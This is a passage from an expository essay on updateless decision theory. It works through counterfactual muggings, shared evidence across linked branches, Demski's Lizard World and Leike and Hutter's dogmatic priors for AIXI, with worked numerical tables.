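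The economist Mark Machina had stressed the general point in 1989. If an agent's preferences are not separable across events, it can stay dynamically consistent only if its later choices depend on more than the event it has observed. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, show what happens if the agent also updates its beliefs. They use a smaller urn and a smoother model of caution, in which the agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the number of red balls. When the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, ordinary updating gives the hypothesis with fewer red balls a probability of 0.417. To keep to its plan, the agent must instead use 0.459 if yellow would have paid nothing and 0.376 if it would have paid a prize. The payoff on the branch that did not occur therefore affects the agent's beliefs instead of its preferences.

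### A test for links

Hanany and Klibanoff define dynamic consistency by comparing the agent's plan only with alternatives that have the same results if the observed event does not occur. They explain why with the example of a person who divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. Once one event has happened, the person would prefer to have bet everything on it, but that would have meant betting less on the others, so this preference does not count against the original plan.

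The same restriction gives a test for whether a choice is linked. The choice is linked if changing the act in its branch, while the acts in all other branches stay fixed, changes the payoff or probability of any other branch.

| Act to change | What happens elsewhere | Prior probability that stays decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying an umbrella after a forecast of rain | Nothing moves | None, apart from its effect on the posterior |
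| Retaliating after a theft | Deterrable thieves become more or less likely to steal | The share of thieves who are deterrable |
| Bluffing with a losing card | Carl responds differently when Anna has a winning card | The probability of a winning card, mainly by Carl's prior |
| Taking the lucrative option | No payoff moves, but the whole plan breaks the limit | The probability of the dead end |
| Changing what a note on the fridge leads Anna to do | She does the same in every branch where she finds that note | The odds between the two kinds of bus line |
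| Betting on red after "not yellow" | Nothing moves | The highest probability that the agent allows for red |

With the lucrative option, the agent can't change one act and keep the rest of an acceptable plan, which is a sign that the branches are not independent. In the last case, the test shows no link between the branches, but the choice still depends on what yellow would have paid. Passing the test therefore guarantees agreement with Bayesian choice only if the agent ranks plans by expected utility.

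The test holds fixed the agent's own acts, but not other people's responses to its plan. So it does not hold the thief's decision fixed, even though he made it before Anna made hers. Anyone who treats his decision as settled, and asks only what retaliation would achieve now, will find that Anna's choice changes nothing in other branches and will conclude, as an updating agent would, that she should let him go.

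## Which evidence still counts when branches are linked

After seeing the film of Omega's toss, Anna and Ben still disagreed just as much about whether to pay, because the film showed them only which branch they were in. Other evidence can bring them to agree, but only if the linked branches share it. This follows from the sum used to calculate a plan's ex ante value.

### The part of the sum that an act can change

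Suppose an agent is choosing the act its plan prescribes for one history. A change of act alters what happens in that history's own branch, and perhaps in others linked to it. Call this group of branches L. All the other branches together contribute a fixed amount, K, so the plan's value is

U(π) = K + Σ<sub>o in L</sub> P(o) · u(o, π).

Now let C be evidence that the agent has in every branch of L. Each branch weight in the sum equals P(C) times P(o|C), so P(C) comes out as a common factor:

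U(π) = K + P(C) · Σ<sub>o in L</sub> P(o|C) · u(o, π).

If the act can't change the probability of C, neither K nor P(C) affects which act is best. The agent therefore chooses as though it had updated only on C.

For a branch-local choice, L contains a single branch and C can be the agent's whole history, which gives the Bayesian answer again. In the Omega case, L contains a heads branch and a tails branch. C is then whatever Anna would know in both, which excludes the result of the toss that separates them.

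As C grows, two agents' weights P(o|C) converge under the same conditions as any other posteriors. The two shopkeepers disagreed about retaliating because they had different estimates of how many would-be thieves could be deterred. If records from other towns showed that threats had deterred 900 would-be thieves in 1,000, and both shopkeepers started with reasonably open minds, both would plan to retaliate. They would have read the records whether or not a thief then came, whereas the theft itself happens only in some of the linked branches.

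### Tosses seen before the deal

Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias. Anna's prior for its chance of heads is Beta(1, 1), so she expects heads with probability 0.5. Ben's is Beta(1, 999), so he expects heads with probability 0.001. Omega offers the usual $100 against $10,000, so paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads exceeds 1/101. On the first toss, paying has an expected value of $4,950 for Anna and −$89.90 for Ben.

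Before offering any deal, though, Omega tosses the coin 1,000 times in front of them, and 500 tosses land heads. It then tosses the coin once more, gets tails and asks each for $100. They would have watched the same 1,000 tosses if the last one had landed heads, so those tosses belong to C. Given C, Anna's weight on heads is 0.50 and Ben's is 501/2,000, or about 0.25. Paying is now worth about $2,430 to Ben, and both pay.

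Ben needed far fewer tosses. After 20 with ten heads, his weight on heads would have been 11/1,020, just above the threshold of 1/101. A less generous deal would require more. With a prize of $200 the threshold is one third, so after the 1,000 tosses Anna would pay and Ben would still refuse. If heads kept coming up half the time, he would pay too after about 2,000.

Anna and Ben saw exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Anna's prior gave this result a probability of 1 in 1,001, while Ben's gave it less than 1 in 10<sup>187</sup>. Ben's probability is his P(C), so it cancels.

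### A coin tossed at the outset

Suppose instead that Omega tosses the coin once, at the start, and it lands tails. Anna and Ben have seen nothing that bears on the coin, so they have no shared evidence to change their weights. Ben's weight on heads is 0.001, and he refuses no matter how many witnesses to the toss he later meets.

Evidence that arrives after the toss can still count, because the order doesn't matter in itself. Suppose that after this first toss Omega tosses the same coin 1,000 more times, and 500 land heads. Suppose also that if the first toss had landed heads, Omega would have predicted Ben's response to tails followed by whatever later tosses actually occurred. The linked branches then share the later tosses. By Ben's prior, the odds of heads to tails on the first toss, given those later tosses, are 501 to 1,499, exactly as when he saw the 1,000 tosses first, so he pays.

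For evidence that the two branches can't share, we need to know what Omega does in the heads branch. Let e be something Ben observes after tails, such as a call from a friend who watched the toss and tells him it was tails. Suppose this call happens in one of every 20 tails histories.

Omega might simulate the tails branch once, with each possible sequel as likely to turn up as it would be in reality. A plan to pay after the phone call then earns the prize in only one simulation in 20, and costs $100 in only one real tails history in 20. The condition for paying is

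P(H) · P(e|T) · b > P(T) · P(e|T) · c,

and P(e|T) cancels. The original odds remain, and Ben refuses whether or not his friend rings.

Omega might instead test a single history. If the coin lands heads, it checks only what Ben would do after tails and the phone call. Paying after the call then earns the whole prize, while the cost arises only in the rare history where the friend rings:

P(H) · b > P(T) · P(e|T) · c.

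Under Ben's prior, the left side is $10 and the right side is about $5, so he pays if the phone rings and refuses if it doesn't. The condition is easier to meet when the tested history is rarer, and Ben would pay in any tested history with a probability below about one in ten. Anna's plan is the same, since she has no reason to pay in a history that Omega never checks.

| What Omega checks if the coin lands heads | Condition for paying after tails and e | Odds that matter |
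|---|---|---|
| The response to tails, with the same later events as in the heads branch | P(H) · P(e\|H) · b > P(T) · P(e\|T) · c | Prior odds adjusted for e |
| One tails history, drawn at its natural rate | P(H) · b > P(T) · c | Prior odds |
| The response to e alone | P(H) · b > P(T) · P(e\|T) · c | Prior odds divided by P(e\|T) |

Ben paid only after the phone call because he learned from it that he was in the history Omega tests. If he believed the call at all, it also made him surer that the coin had landed tails, which would give an updating agent no reason to pay.

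### Which earlier self to consult

A writer who posts as Diffractor reaches a similar rule in a different way in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*. An agent's beliefs change as it learns, so it has to choose which of them to use when judging how an act affects other branches. Diffractor says it should use the beliefs of the latest version of itself that didn't yet know which branch it would end up in.

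Diffractor rules out the alternatives. A version of you in the other branch isn't in your past, so it can't commit you to anything, and you may not be able to work out what it believes. You don't have your future beliefs yet. A past self from after the toss would say that the matter was settled and not worth paying for. A past self from long before the toss would rather wait to commit until it knew more. After the 1,000 tosses, the version of Ben that qualifies is the one just before the last toss, who gave heads a probability of 0.25. If Omega tossed only once, at the outset, it is the Ben who had only his prior.

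Diffractor, who admits to still being somewhat confused about the question, is designing an agent with limited foresight that can depart from the rule. If an act's direct effects turn out to be far more important than the agent's earlier self expected, they can outweigh that self's promise. The updateless agent defined here has no such exception because its plan already covers every history.

The same post describes a way of updating, due to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, that never gives an agent a reason to depart from its earlier plan. Besides its beliefs about what happens from now on, the agent keeps the probability of getting into its present situation and the expected utility that comes from not getting into it. Kosoy's agents plan for the worst case among several environments, but we can adapt the method to Anna. When the coin lands tails, the probability is 0.5, and the expected utility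 is $5,000 if she is someone who pays and nothing if she isn't. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000, or $4,950, as before. Shared evidence multiplies both numbers by P(C), so Anna can safely forget how improbable that evidence was, but not the odds between the two branches.

### One coin every week, or a new toss every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega returns every week, forever, after the first mugging and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 each week that a simulated version of you paid on tails.

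Each week adds the same term to the plan's value, apart from a discount for delay, which Demski includes to keep the endless total finite. Paying in only some weeks has a value between those of always paying and never paying, so the best plan is one of the extremes. Anna pays every week, while Ben, with his 0.001, never pays. The hundredth visit is evidence in a sense, but it leaves the odds unchanged because it was certain to happen in the tails branch, so P(e|T) is 1.

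Demski expects many readers who would pay once to grow reluctant as the weeks go on. By the hundredth week, he writes, "you may feel yourself the fool" for giving up so much for a world that never existed. But the calculation gives no reason to stop at any particular week. It would have been the same if Omega had come once and asked for a standing order of $100 a week, and the hundredth payment would have been no more or less justified than the first.

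Now suppose Omega tosses the coin again each week and bases that week's deal on the result. When Anna decides what to do on this week's tails, the only other branch she affects is the one where this week's toss landed heads. Both branches contain all the earlier results, so those results are shared evidence. Suppose tails and heads alternate for 100 weeks, starting with tails. The table shows what each agent ends up with in this case, and in the case where Omega tosses once at the start, gets tails, and uses that result every week.

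| Agent | One toss, used for 100 weeks | A new toss each week, half of them heads |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, prior Beta(1, 1) | −$10,000 | $495,000 |
| Ben, prior Beta(1, 999) | $0 | $396,000 |
| An updating agent that refuses on every tails | $0 | $0 |

Ben refuses for the first 20 weeks of new tosses and pays from the 21st. Demski wants an agent that faces muggings on independent coins to eventually learn to give Omega the $100. Ben learns to do so because his prior allows one toss to be evidence about the next. If he had treated the tosses as unrelated and given each a 0.001 probability of heads, no number of past results would have changed his estimate.

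With new tosses, Anna also sees both outcomes. She pays $100 in about half the weeks and collects $10,000 in the others, so her bank balance grows. With one toss that landed tails, she sees only the payments. The two situations were equally good under her prior, since each week had an expected value of $4,950 in both.

### A digit of π

For readers who would happily keep paying forever, Demski replaces the coin with a digit in the binary expansion of π, using the same digit every week. Suppose 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, and the digit is in fact 0. Anna hasn't worked it out and gives each value a probability of one half, so her calculation is the same as for the coin, and she pays.

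One week she runs the calculation and finds that the digit is 0. If her plan still gives each value one half, she learns which of the linked branches she is in, as surely as she did by seeing the coin, but her weights stay the same. She keeps paying for the sake of a branch in which π has a different digit. No consistent world has a different π, whereas we can describe a consistent world where Nesov's coin landed heads, even though it was bound to land tails.

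*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* addresses this consequence directly. If an AI can bet on digits of π much as it bets on coins, then staying consistent with its earlier plans seems to require an unchanging prior over mathematical facts. It would keep paying even once the digit looked as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post raises the questions of whether this can be avoided and what such a prior could look like. One commenter replies that the mugging isn't well defined when it depends on a mathematical fact. This kind of difficulty does arise if Anna does the calculation herself. Omega can work out what she would do if told that a coin had landed tails, but it is much less clear what she would do after calculating correctly in a world where the answer was different.

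The fork is also harder to locate. A coin has a time before the toss, but the digits of π never change, so only how much the agent has calculated can separate "before" from "after". In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposes to set this dividing point by choosing the policy early. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The agent then uses these early probabilities to choose a policy for how to use what the inductor finds when it runs for longer. Demski doubts that this offers the kind of insight a real solution would, but it clarifies what the agent has to decide.

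Suppose Anna picks her policy after a minute's thought, and Ben picks his after spending a day computing the first million binary digits of π. Omega uses the 10,000th digit, which is 0. Anna considers 0 and 1 equally likely when she chooses, so she plans to pay. Ben already knows the digit is 0 and plans to refuse. Years later both know the digit, but Anna still pays and Ben still refuses. They might have begun with identical opinions about π, so the difference comes from how much each had calculated before choosing a policy.

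If Omega used a new digit each week, one that neither of them had computed, the earlier digits would be shared evidence about the next. An agent that started out suspicious of 1s could learn from them that about half the digits are 1s, just as Ben learned about the coin.

### The same agent can do both

Kosoy, commenting on Demski's essay, writes that an agent cannot be perfectly "priorist", her word for updateless, and still learn. She takes learning to mean eventually moving to something like a posterior, which an agent can't do while it is permanently linked to a world that did not occur. She favours sticking to the prior about physical facts and learning about mathematical ones. Her claim holds for choices that remain linked to such a world, but the same agent can learn as well as any Bayesian for choices that aren't.

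For example, suppose Omega has two coins, one bronze and one silver. It first tosses the bronze coin once and gets tails, then tosses the silver coin 1,000 times and gets 500 heads. For each coin, Anna has a Beta(1, 1) prior and Ben has a Beta(1, 999) prior, and both consider the coins unrelated.

| Choice | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price for a ticket worth $1 if the next silver toss is heads | $0.50 | $0.25 |
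| Highest price for a ticket worth $1 if the bronze toss was tails | $1 | $1 |
| Omega's request for $100 if the next silver toss is tails | Pays | Pays |
| Omega's request for $100 because the bronze toss was tails | Pays | Refuses |

Ben started out willing to pay a tenth of a cent for the first ticket and now offers 25 cents. He uses what he has learned about the silver coin both when he bets on it and when Omega asks him for money over it. His answer about the bronze coin still comes from the probability of 0.001 he started with. All four responses are part of a single plan that he chose using his prior.

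Ben's willingness to pay over the silver coin depends on having no links to branches outside the shared evidence. Suppose there had been a one per cent chance that Omega would call off the silver tosses before they began and instead give $1 to anyone who would have refused to pay after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and then a tail. That branch doesn't contain the 1,000 tosses, so they are no longer common to all the branches that the choice affects, and the fork moves back to before the first toss. P(C) now multiplies the value of Omega's deal but not that of the extra dollar, so it no longer cancels.

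Under Anna's prior, paying still adds about $4.90 to the expected value of her plan and gives up one cent, so she pays. Ben's prior assigns the history he is in a probability of less than one in 10<sup>187</sup>, so a deal worth $2,430 within that history adds almost nothing to his plan. He refuses in order to keep a one per cent chance of a dollar, even though he knows he didn't get the dollar. A longer run of silver tosses, half of them heads, wouldn't change his choice, because it would make P(C) even smaller.

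## Hypotheses that reward conduct in other worlds

Ben refused to pay over the silver coin because of a world in which Omega had called off the tosses, although he knew he wasn't in that world. That example had only one such world, but a prior broad enough to cover everything that might be true has a great many, including some where a being rewards the agent for what it would have done elsewhere. An updateless agent gives each of these worlds its prior weight, so whether one of its choices is branch-local depends on every world in its prior, not only on the situation it is in.

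Anna's umbrella was a branch-local choice, but a small addition to her prior can link it. By her original prior, planning to carry the umbrella after a forecast of rain is worth 0.82 more than planning to go without. Suppose she now also gives probability q to finding herself in a distant country instead of her town. A rich eccentric there rewards anyone who would have gone without an umbrella after a forecast of rain in Anna's town. If the reward is worth R to her, she plans to leave the umbrella at home when

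q · R > (1 − q) · 0.82.

If q is one per cent, any reward worth more than about 81 is enough. Anna then walks out into the rain she expects, knowing that she is in her own town and that nobody there will reward her. The weather, the forecast and the umbrella are unchanged, but her plan for one branch now affects her payoff in another. The proof that the best plan matches Bayesian choice does not cover such cases.

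### Lizard World

Demski describes a more elaborate case in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The agent's prior gives a probability of one half to ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would. An updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega on Earth if the lizards offer more than Omega does.

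An agent that imitates an updating agent to earn the lizards' reward is responding to a link between branches, which a real updating agent wouldn't do. Demski therefore exempts this motive from the lizards' test, and remarks that their offer is itself a counterfactual mugging.

Suppose Anna gives Lizard World a weight of q and Earth a weight of 1 − q. On Earth she will face Nesov's original problem with a fair coin, where a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. If the lizards give R to those who would refuse Omega, Anna refuses when q · R is greater than (1 − q) · $4,950.

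| Lizards' reward | Weight on Lizard World above which Anna refuses Omega |
|---|---|
| $4,950 | 0.5 |
| $100,000 | 0.047 |
| $1 million | 0.0049 |
| $1 billion | 0.000005 |

When Omega asks for money, Anna can see that she is on Earth and would bet against being in Lizard World at any odds, but she still refuses to pay. The two worlds diverge before she observes anything, so all her evidence about which one she is in comes after they diverge. An updateless neighbour whose prior doesn't include Lizard World pays Omega, even though he and Anna agree about everything they can see. Since Anna refuses, as an updating agent would, an onlooker might conclude that she had updated on the coin.

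These lizards affect only linked choices, because in any other choice an updateless agent already does what they reward. But a broad prior can also include beings that reward other conduct, such as the eccentric who cares about umbrellas.

Demski thinks the usual way of analysing decision problems hides this difficulty. People normally give the agent the probabilities stated in the problem, as though it had come into existence with exactly that prior and met Omega at once. Even this takes some interpretation, because Nesov's story begins after the coin has landed tails, and the analyst has to construct an earlier prior in which heads was still possible. A more realistic agent has lived for some time and learned enough to be confident that Omega's offer is genuine. It will pay only if nothing else in its prior outweighs the offer, and Demski considers this condition implausible.

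Demski thinks an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, so he doesn't see a narrow one as the answer. The Solomonoff prior, a standard example of a broad prior, favours worlds that short computer programs can generate but still covers many bizarre ones. He concluded that an updateless agent with this prior would probably fail to learn, because it would obey the arbitrary demands of imaginary lizards.

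### Updating agents and strange hypotheses

Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, doubted that this problem was special to updateless agents. His example was a Bayesian who starts out fairly sure of a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not having eaten apples. This Bayesian would never eat apples. Dai asked how this differed in principle from refusing Omega for the sake of a reward in another branch. He also asked why a reasonable prior, which would presumably give such gods very little probability, wouldn't solve the problem.

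A theorem about updating agents supports his comparison. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a prior over all computable environments, updates on everything it observes, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They show that for any computable policy, some such prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected future reward is not too low.

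Suppose a policy is always to press the left of two buttons. A "dogmatic" prior for this policy gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses the left button, but pays nothing ever again once it presses the right one. The remaining ε/(1 + ε) of the weight goes to an ordinary broad prior. Pressing the right button earns nothing in the first environment and at most 1 in the others, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.0099 if ε is 0.01. AIXI therefore presses the left button whenever the ordinary prior leads it to expect more than 0.01 from doing so.

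Experience doesn't weaken the threat. Until AIXI presses the right button, the punishing environment assigns every observation the same probability as the ordinary prior does, so every likelihood ratio between them is 1. Anna likewise could not tell from late buses whether the line had old buses or too few drivers. The posterior probability of the threat stays at its initial 99 per cent, although AIXI updates correctly at every step.

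Demski accepted Dai's point but answered that updateless agents have a second problem. An updating agent's prior specifies how probable each observation is under a strange hypothesis, so observations can count against the hypothesis. People can also correct the agent with feedback on how valuable its acts were. Neither remedy reduces the lizards' influence on an updateless agent, because that influence depends on their prior weight, which evidence and feedback on Earth do not change.

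A change to Dai's example shows the difference. Suppose apple trees have blue leaves in any world with the god, and Anna sees one with green leaves. If she updates, she concludes that her world has no such god and eats an apple. Suppose also that the god of the blue-leaved world rewards people who would have gone without apples in a green-leaved one. Anna still eats the apple if she updates, but she may not if she is updateless, even though she is just as certain that her own world has no such god.

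The two problems also differ in that an experiment could help AIXI but not Anna. AIXI would find out whether the threat was real by pressing the right button once. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate AIXI's failure to converge on the best behaviour. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as though it were true. With ε at 0.01, AIXI would pick one of the ordinary environments about one time in a hundred, so it would probably press the right button soon. That would be a terrible mistake if the threat were real, but otherwise it would free the agent from the threat. Anna has no comparable experiment to run on the lizards, since she already knows which world she is in.

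Dai's suggestion of using a reasonable prior is harder to answer. If the lizards offer a million dollars, a prior that assigns the lizards' existence a probability below about 0.5% doesn't change how Anna deals with Omega. Dai sees working out what priors should contain as part of philosophy, and didn't think Demski's examples revealed a separate problem about learning.

Demski doubts that a preference for simple hypotheses would be enough. It would help if the lizards cared only about Earth, because a hypothesis that singled out one planet among all possible worlds would need a longer description and so get less weight. But the lizards might reward conduct in a great many worlds, and then the description wouldn't need to mention Earth.

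### Whether opposite hypotheses cancel

Another commenter pointed out that for every world where lizards reward some act, there may be one where anti-lizards penalise it. The lizards would change what an updateless agent does only if they had more weight than the anti-lizards. Omega and No-mega are balanced in the same way, except that no one has stated the probabilities for the lizards and anti-lizards.

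Cancellation is plausible because "reward those who refuse" is about as simple a rule as "reward those who pay". But the two may not be close enough in simplicity to cancel. Under the Solomonoff prior, adding one binary digit to a program halves its weight, so two hypotheses that are almost mirror images could have weights of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent. Suppose Anna gives the larger weight to lizards who reward refusing Omega, and the smaller to lizards who reward paying. If each group offers $1 million, refusing has a net expected gain of $1,000 from the lizards but an expected loss of about $4,935 on Earth, so she pays. If each offers $10 million, the net expected gain from the lizards is $10,000, so she refuses. The larger the rewards, the closer the two weights must be to keep the lizards from changing her choice.

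Demski replied that the commenter was right and that he had overstated the problem. He no longer claimed that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably fail to learn, but he still doubted that everything would cancel. He thought that unless someone had designed the broad prior with this problem in mind, the agent would probably face many situations in which worlds we would consider delusional influenced it more than its knowledge of its own branch did.

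This is a judgement about what a typical broad prior contains, and neither side calculated it. By comparing plans, we can work out how much imbalance would change a given choice, but not how much imbalance to expect.

Someone else in the discussion argued that a real agent has limited time to think, and would usually gain more by considering likely worlds than by working out what lizards want. Lizards with similar limits would have little reason to work out what people on Earth would do. This might lead a real agent to ignore the lizards, but the ideal updateless agent has no such limits.

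### Limits on the reward

Several of these examples use very large rewards to make up for very small weights. This only works up to a point if the agent's utility is bounded, meaning that outcomes can be only so good or so bad for it. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, worlds with a total weight of q can change the difference in ex ante value between two plans by at most q. When the better act on Earth adds more than q to a plan's ex ante value, no reward in those worlds can reverse the choice.

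In his reply to Dai, Demski pointed out that if utility is bounded, lizards who reward conduct in many worlds would have to divide a limited reward among those worlds, which leaves less for good behaviour on Earth. He found this about as reassuring as giving the lizards less weight. But he also saw that the lizards could avoid dividing the reward by reserving it for agents that refuse every counterfactual mugging in every other world, so that a single payment on Earth would forfeit all of it.

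Suppose Earth has a weight of 0.5, Lizard World has 0.1, and 999 other worlds share the remaining 0.4. Agreeing to pay an Omega has an expected value of g in every world except Lizard World, where the lizards can give at most R.

| How the lizards give their reward | What refusing gains | What refusing loses | Reward needed for the agent to refuse on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of R for each world in which the agent would refuse | 0.0001R | 0.5g | More than 5,000g |
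| All of R, but only if the agent would refuse in every world | 0.1R | 0.9g | More than 9g |

The first row counts only the gain and loss from refusing on Earth, and the second covers all thousand worlds. If g is 0.01 and no reward can be worth more than 1, R is at most 100g. In that case, lizards who divide their reward can't affect what the agent does on Earth, but lizards who insist on every world can.

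A bound also does little to limit the influence of a hypothesis with a large weight. The rewards in Leike and Hutter's theorem never exceed 1, yet the dogmatic prior still determines what AIXI does because it gives the threat a probability close to 1. Likewise, if Lizard World has half the prior, the lizards only have to offer slightly more than Omega does.

### Puppies and rainbows

Worlds can also be linked without any lizards, if the agent cares about what happens in more than one of them. This came up when Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, questioned whether updateless agents had any trouble learning. He imagined two envelopes, one holding $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation that reveals which is which. An updateless machine runs the computation and opens the right envelope if it has enough time, and otherwise opens neither.

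In *Geometric UDT*, Demski recast the question in terms of values. Suppose the designers of a powerful machine have narrowed down what people value to two possibilities they consider equally likely, puppies or rainbows. The machine needs only three seconds of observation to find out which is correct. Filling the universe with whichever people value is worth 100 if it is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies, which are harder to make. The other is worth nothing.

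The machine's plan must specify what to make in each of the two possible worlds, the puppy world and the rainbow world. In the first version, people care only about what the machine makes in the world they actually live in. Demski then considers a second version, in which people who value puppies want them equally in both worlds, and people who value rainbows want the same for rainbows.

| Plan | Ex ante value if only one's own world counts | Ex ante value if both worlds count equally |
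|---|---|---|
| Make whatever proves to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever proves to be worthless | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, the machine follows its observation under any prior that rules out neither possibility. If p is the prior probability that puppies are valuable, following the observation yields 90p + 100(1 − p). Always making puppies yields only 90p, and always making rainbows yields only 100(1 − p). Both terms are positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so following the observation is best. The choice in each world is branch-local, and the machine does what an updating machine would do.

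In the second version, always making rainbows is best at even odds, even though the machine still finds out what people value. Always making puppies yields 180p and always making rainbows yields 200(1 − p), so puppies are the better choice when p is above 10/19, or about 0.526. Following the observation yields 90p + 100(1 − p), which is halfway between the other two values, so it never beats both and ties with them only at 10/19.

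If Anna builds such a machine with p at 0.5 and Ben builds one with p at 0.6, hers always makes rainbows and his always makes puppies. Both machines can watch people for a thousand years and become equally certain that people value puppies, not rainbows. Anna's will still make rainbows, because under its prior the rainbows in this world also had value if people turned out to want rainbows.

### How values can reach into another world

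Diffractor, who discovered this effect, calls such values *nosy neighbours* because they concern what happens in worlds other than their own. Slepnev wasn't sure the idea made sense. In his envelope example, it would be like supposing that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski answered that his argument didn't depend on such hypotheses being sensible, since a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to rule out without learning.

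Demski also argued that such hypotheses can make sense. A utility function scores each world by what is true in it, so the score of the puppy world can depend on what a machine makes in the rainbow world only if the puppy world contains facts about the rainbow world. *Geometric UDT* describes how one world can contain facts about another, which Demski calls "windows to other worlds". Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and a utility function could count the puppies in the simulation. Mathematics might also contain an adequate description of both worlds, whether or not anyone simulates them.

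Some people may already have values that reach beyond their own world. For example, someone might care what happens in the Game of Life, a mathematical system in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, in the abstract and apart from any computer that runs it. Dai's formalism allowed for such values from the start. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he also suggested that a general decision theory should by default consider all mathematical structures, partly because people may have direct preferences about them.

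In an earlier online discussion of such values, one participant thought them irrational. He imagined someone who thanks Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and who concludes that eating cows would be wrong even if Zeus had said they had none. Another replied by describing a mathematical universe that had decided torture was good. He wrote that it would not be obviously irrational to hope that a cosmic ray would reverse the values of an agent there. The examples differ because whether cows have feelings may vary between worlds and affects whether eating them is wrong, whereas torture hurts its victims in both worlds, whatever anyone has decided about it.

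Beliefs can have the same effect on an agent that cares only about its own world. Demski supposes that in the puppy world, Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys real puppies based on what the machine does in the simulation. Someone who cares only about real puppies then has a reason to want the machine to make puppies in the rainbow world too. Lizard World has the same structure, since the lizards' rewards depend on what the agent would do on Earth.

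### How strong the link has to be

Most people who care about other worlds presumably care about them less than they care about their own. Let k be the value of a puppy or rainbow in the other world as a fraction of its value at home, so that k is 0 in Demski's first version and 1 in his second. At even odds, following the observation still yields 95, while always making rainbows yields 50(1 + k). The machine therefore follows its observation unless k is above 0.9.

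For other priors, we can consider each world separately. In the puppy world, making puppies adds 90p to the plan's ex ante value, and making rainbows adds 100k(1 − p). In the rainbow world, making rainbows adds 100(1 − p), and making puppies adds 90kp. Following the observation is best if puppies add more in the puppy world and rainbows add more in the rainbow world, which happens when the prior odds of puppies to rainbows, p/(1 − p), lie between 10k/9 and 10/(9k).

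| Concern for the other world, k | Prior probabilities of puppies for which the machine follows its observation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything strictly between 0 and 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 to 0.991 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 1 | Only 0.526, where it ties |

A weak link therefore barely affects learning. With k at 0.1, two machines that started with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 would both make whatever proved valuable. Only a machine with a fairly extreme prior would ignore what it saw. Similarly, if the lizards' weight multiplied by their reward is small compared with what is at stake on Earth, the agent acts as though they weren't in its prior.

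The table assumes that people care about the other world to the same extent whichever values they have. Suppose instead that people who value rainbows want them equally in both worlds, while people who value puppies care only about their own. At even odds, making rainbows in the puppy world adds 50 and making puppies there adds 45, so the machine makes rainbows everywhere.

Demski and Alex Appel had discussed whether such values might be partly self-limiting, because people who care about other worlds could care less about their own. If people who value rainbows must split a fixed amount of concern equally between the worlds, making rainbows in the puppy world adds only 25. The machine then makes puppies there and rainbows in the rainbow world. But if people who value puppies also split their concern equally, making puppies in the puppy world adds only 22.5, and the machine goes back to making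 rainbows in both.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that making only rainbows was the right answer when both worlds count equally. The commenter argued that there is no point in finding out which world we are in if we would want the same thing made in both, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that an even mixture of the two values is the best description of what people want. He disagreed if the probabilities express uncertainty about what people already value, because a machine that made only rainbows would ruin a world that valued puppies. The commenter replied that this distinction does not change the answer if both sets of values extend equally to both worlds.

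Always making rainbows is much riskier than following the observation. With both worlds counted equally, always making rainbows is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies. Following the observation is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies.

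## Whether lasting dependence on the prior is a fault

Anna's machine goes on making rainbows a thousand years after learning that people value puppies. It is following the plan with the highest expected value under the prior she gave it, so it isn't malfunctioning. To say what has gone wrong, if anything, we need to examine the argument for following such a plan.

### The case for following the prior

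If an agent should follow the policy that is best by its own prior, and that prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give, then an updateless agent that passes up the best act in its own branch has a good reason, namely a larger expected gain in other branches. In the dialogue that closes *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski has an imaginary critic make this argument and complain that Demski wants agents to ignore good reasons.

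Yudkowsky's reply to Soto supports the first premise. He wrote that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent punishes it for learning and ends up worse off for doing so. Information can harm an updating agent because it changes what the agent is willing to do for other branches. An updating Anna who foresaw Omega's offer would pay up to $4,950 before the toss for someone to force her to hand over the $100. An updateless Anna doesn't need to be forced, because she never accepted that choosing rationally means doing best in the branch she ends up in.

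Soto shares the intuition behind judging plans in advance, and agrees that an agent that only wants to maximise expected value under its prior should be updateless. But he doubts whether an agent should want that, given the prior it happens to have.

### Prior reasons and good reasons

Demski's critic cites work by the philosopher Levinstein to support the second premise. An agent that values beliefs by the decisions they lead to will usually rate its own beliefs above any alternative it can write down. For example, Anna's prior gives rain a probability of 0.3, and by that prior no other fixed number has a better expected Brier score.

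But "whatever I believe after the forecast" does better still. Anna can therefore regard her later beliefs, or those of a better-informed neighbour, as more accurate than her present ones without knowing what those beliefs are. So an agent doesn't have to regard its prior as the best description available, only as the best it can write down now.

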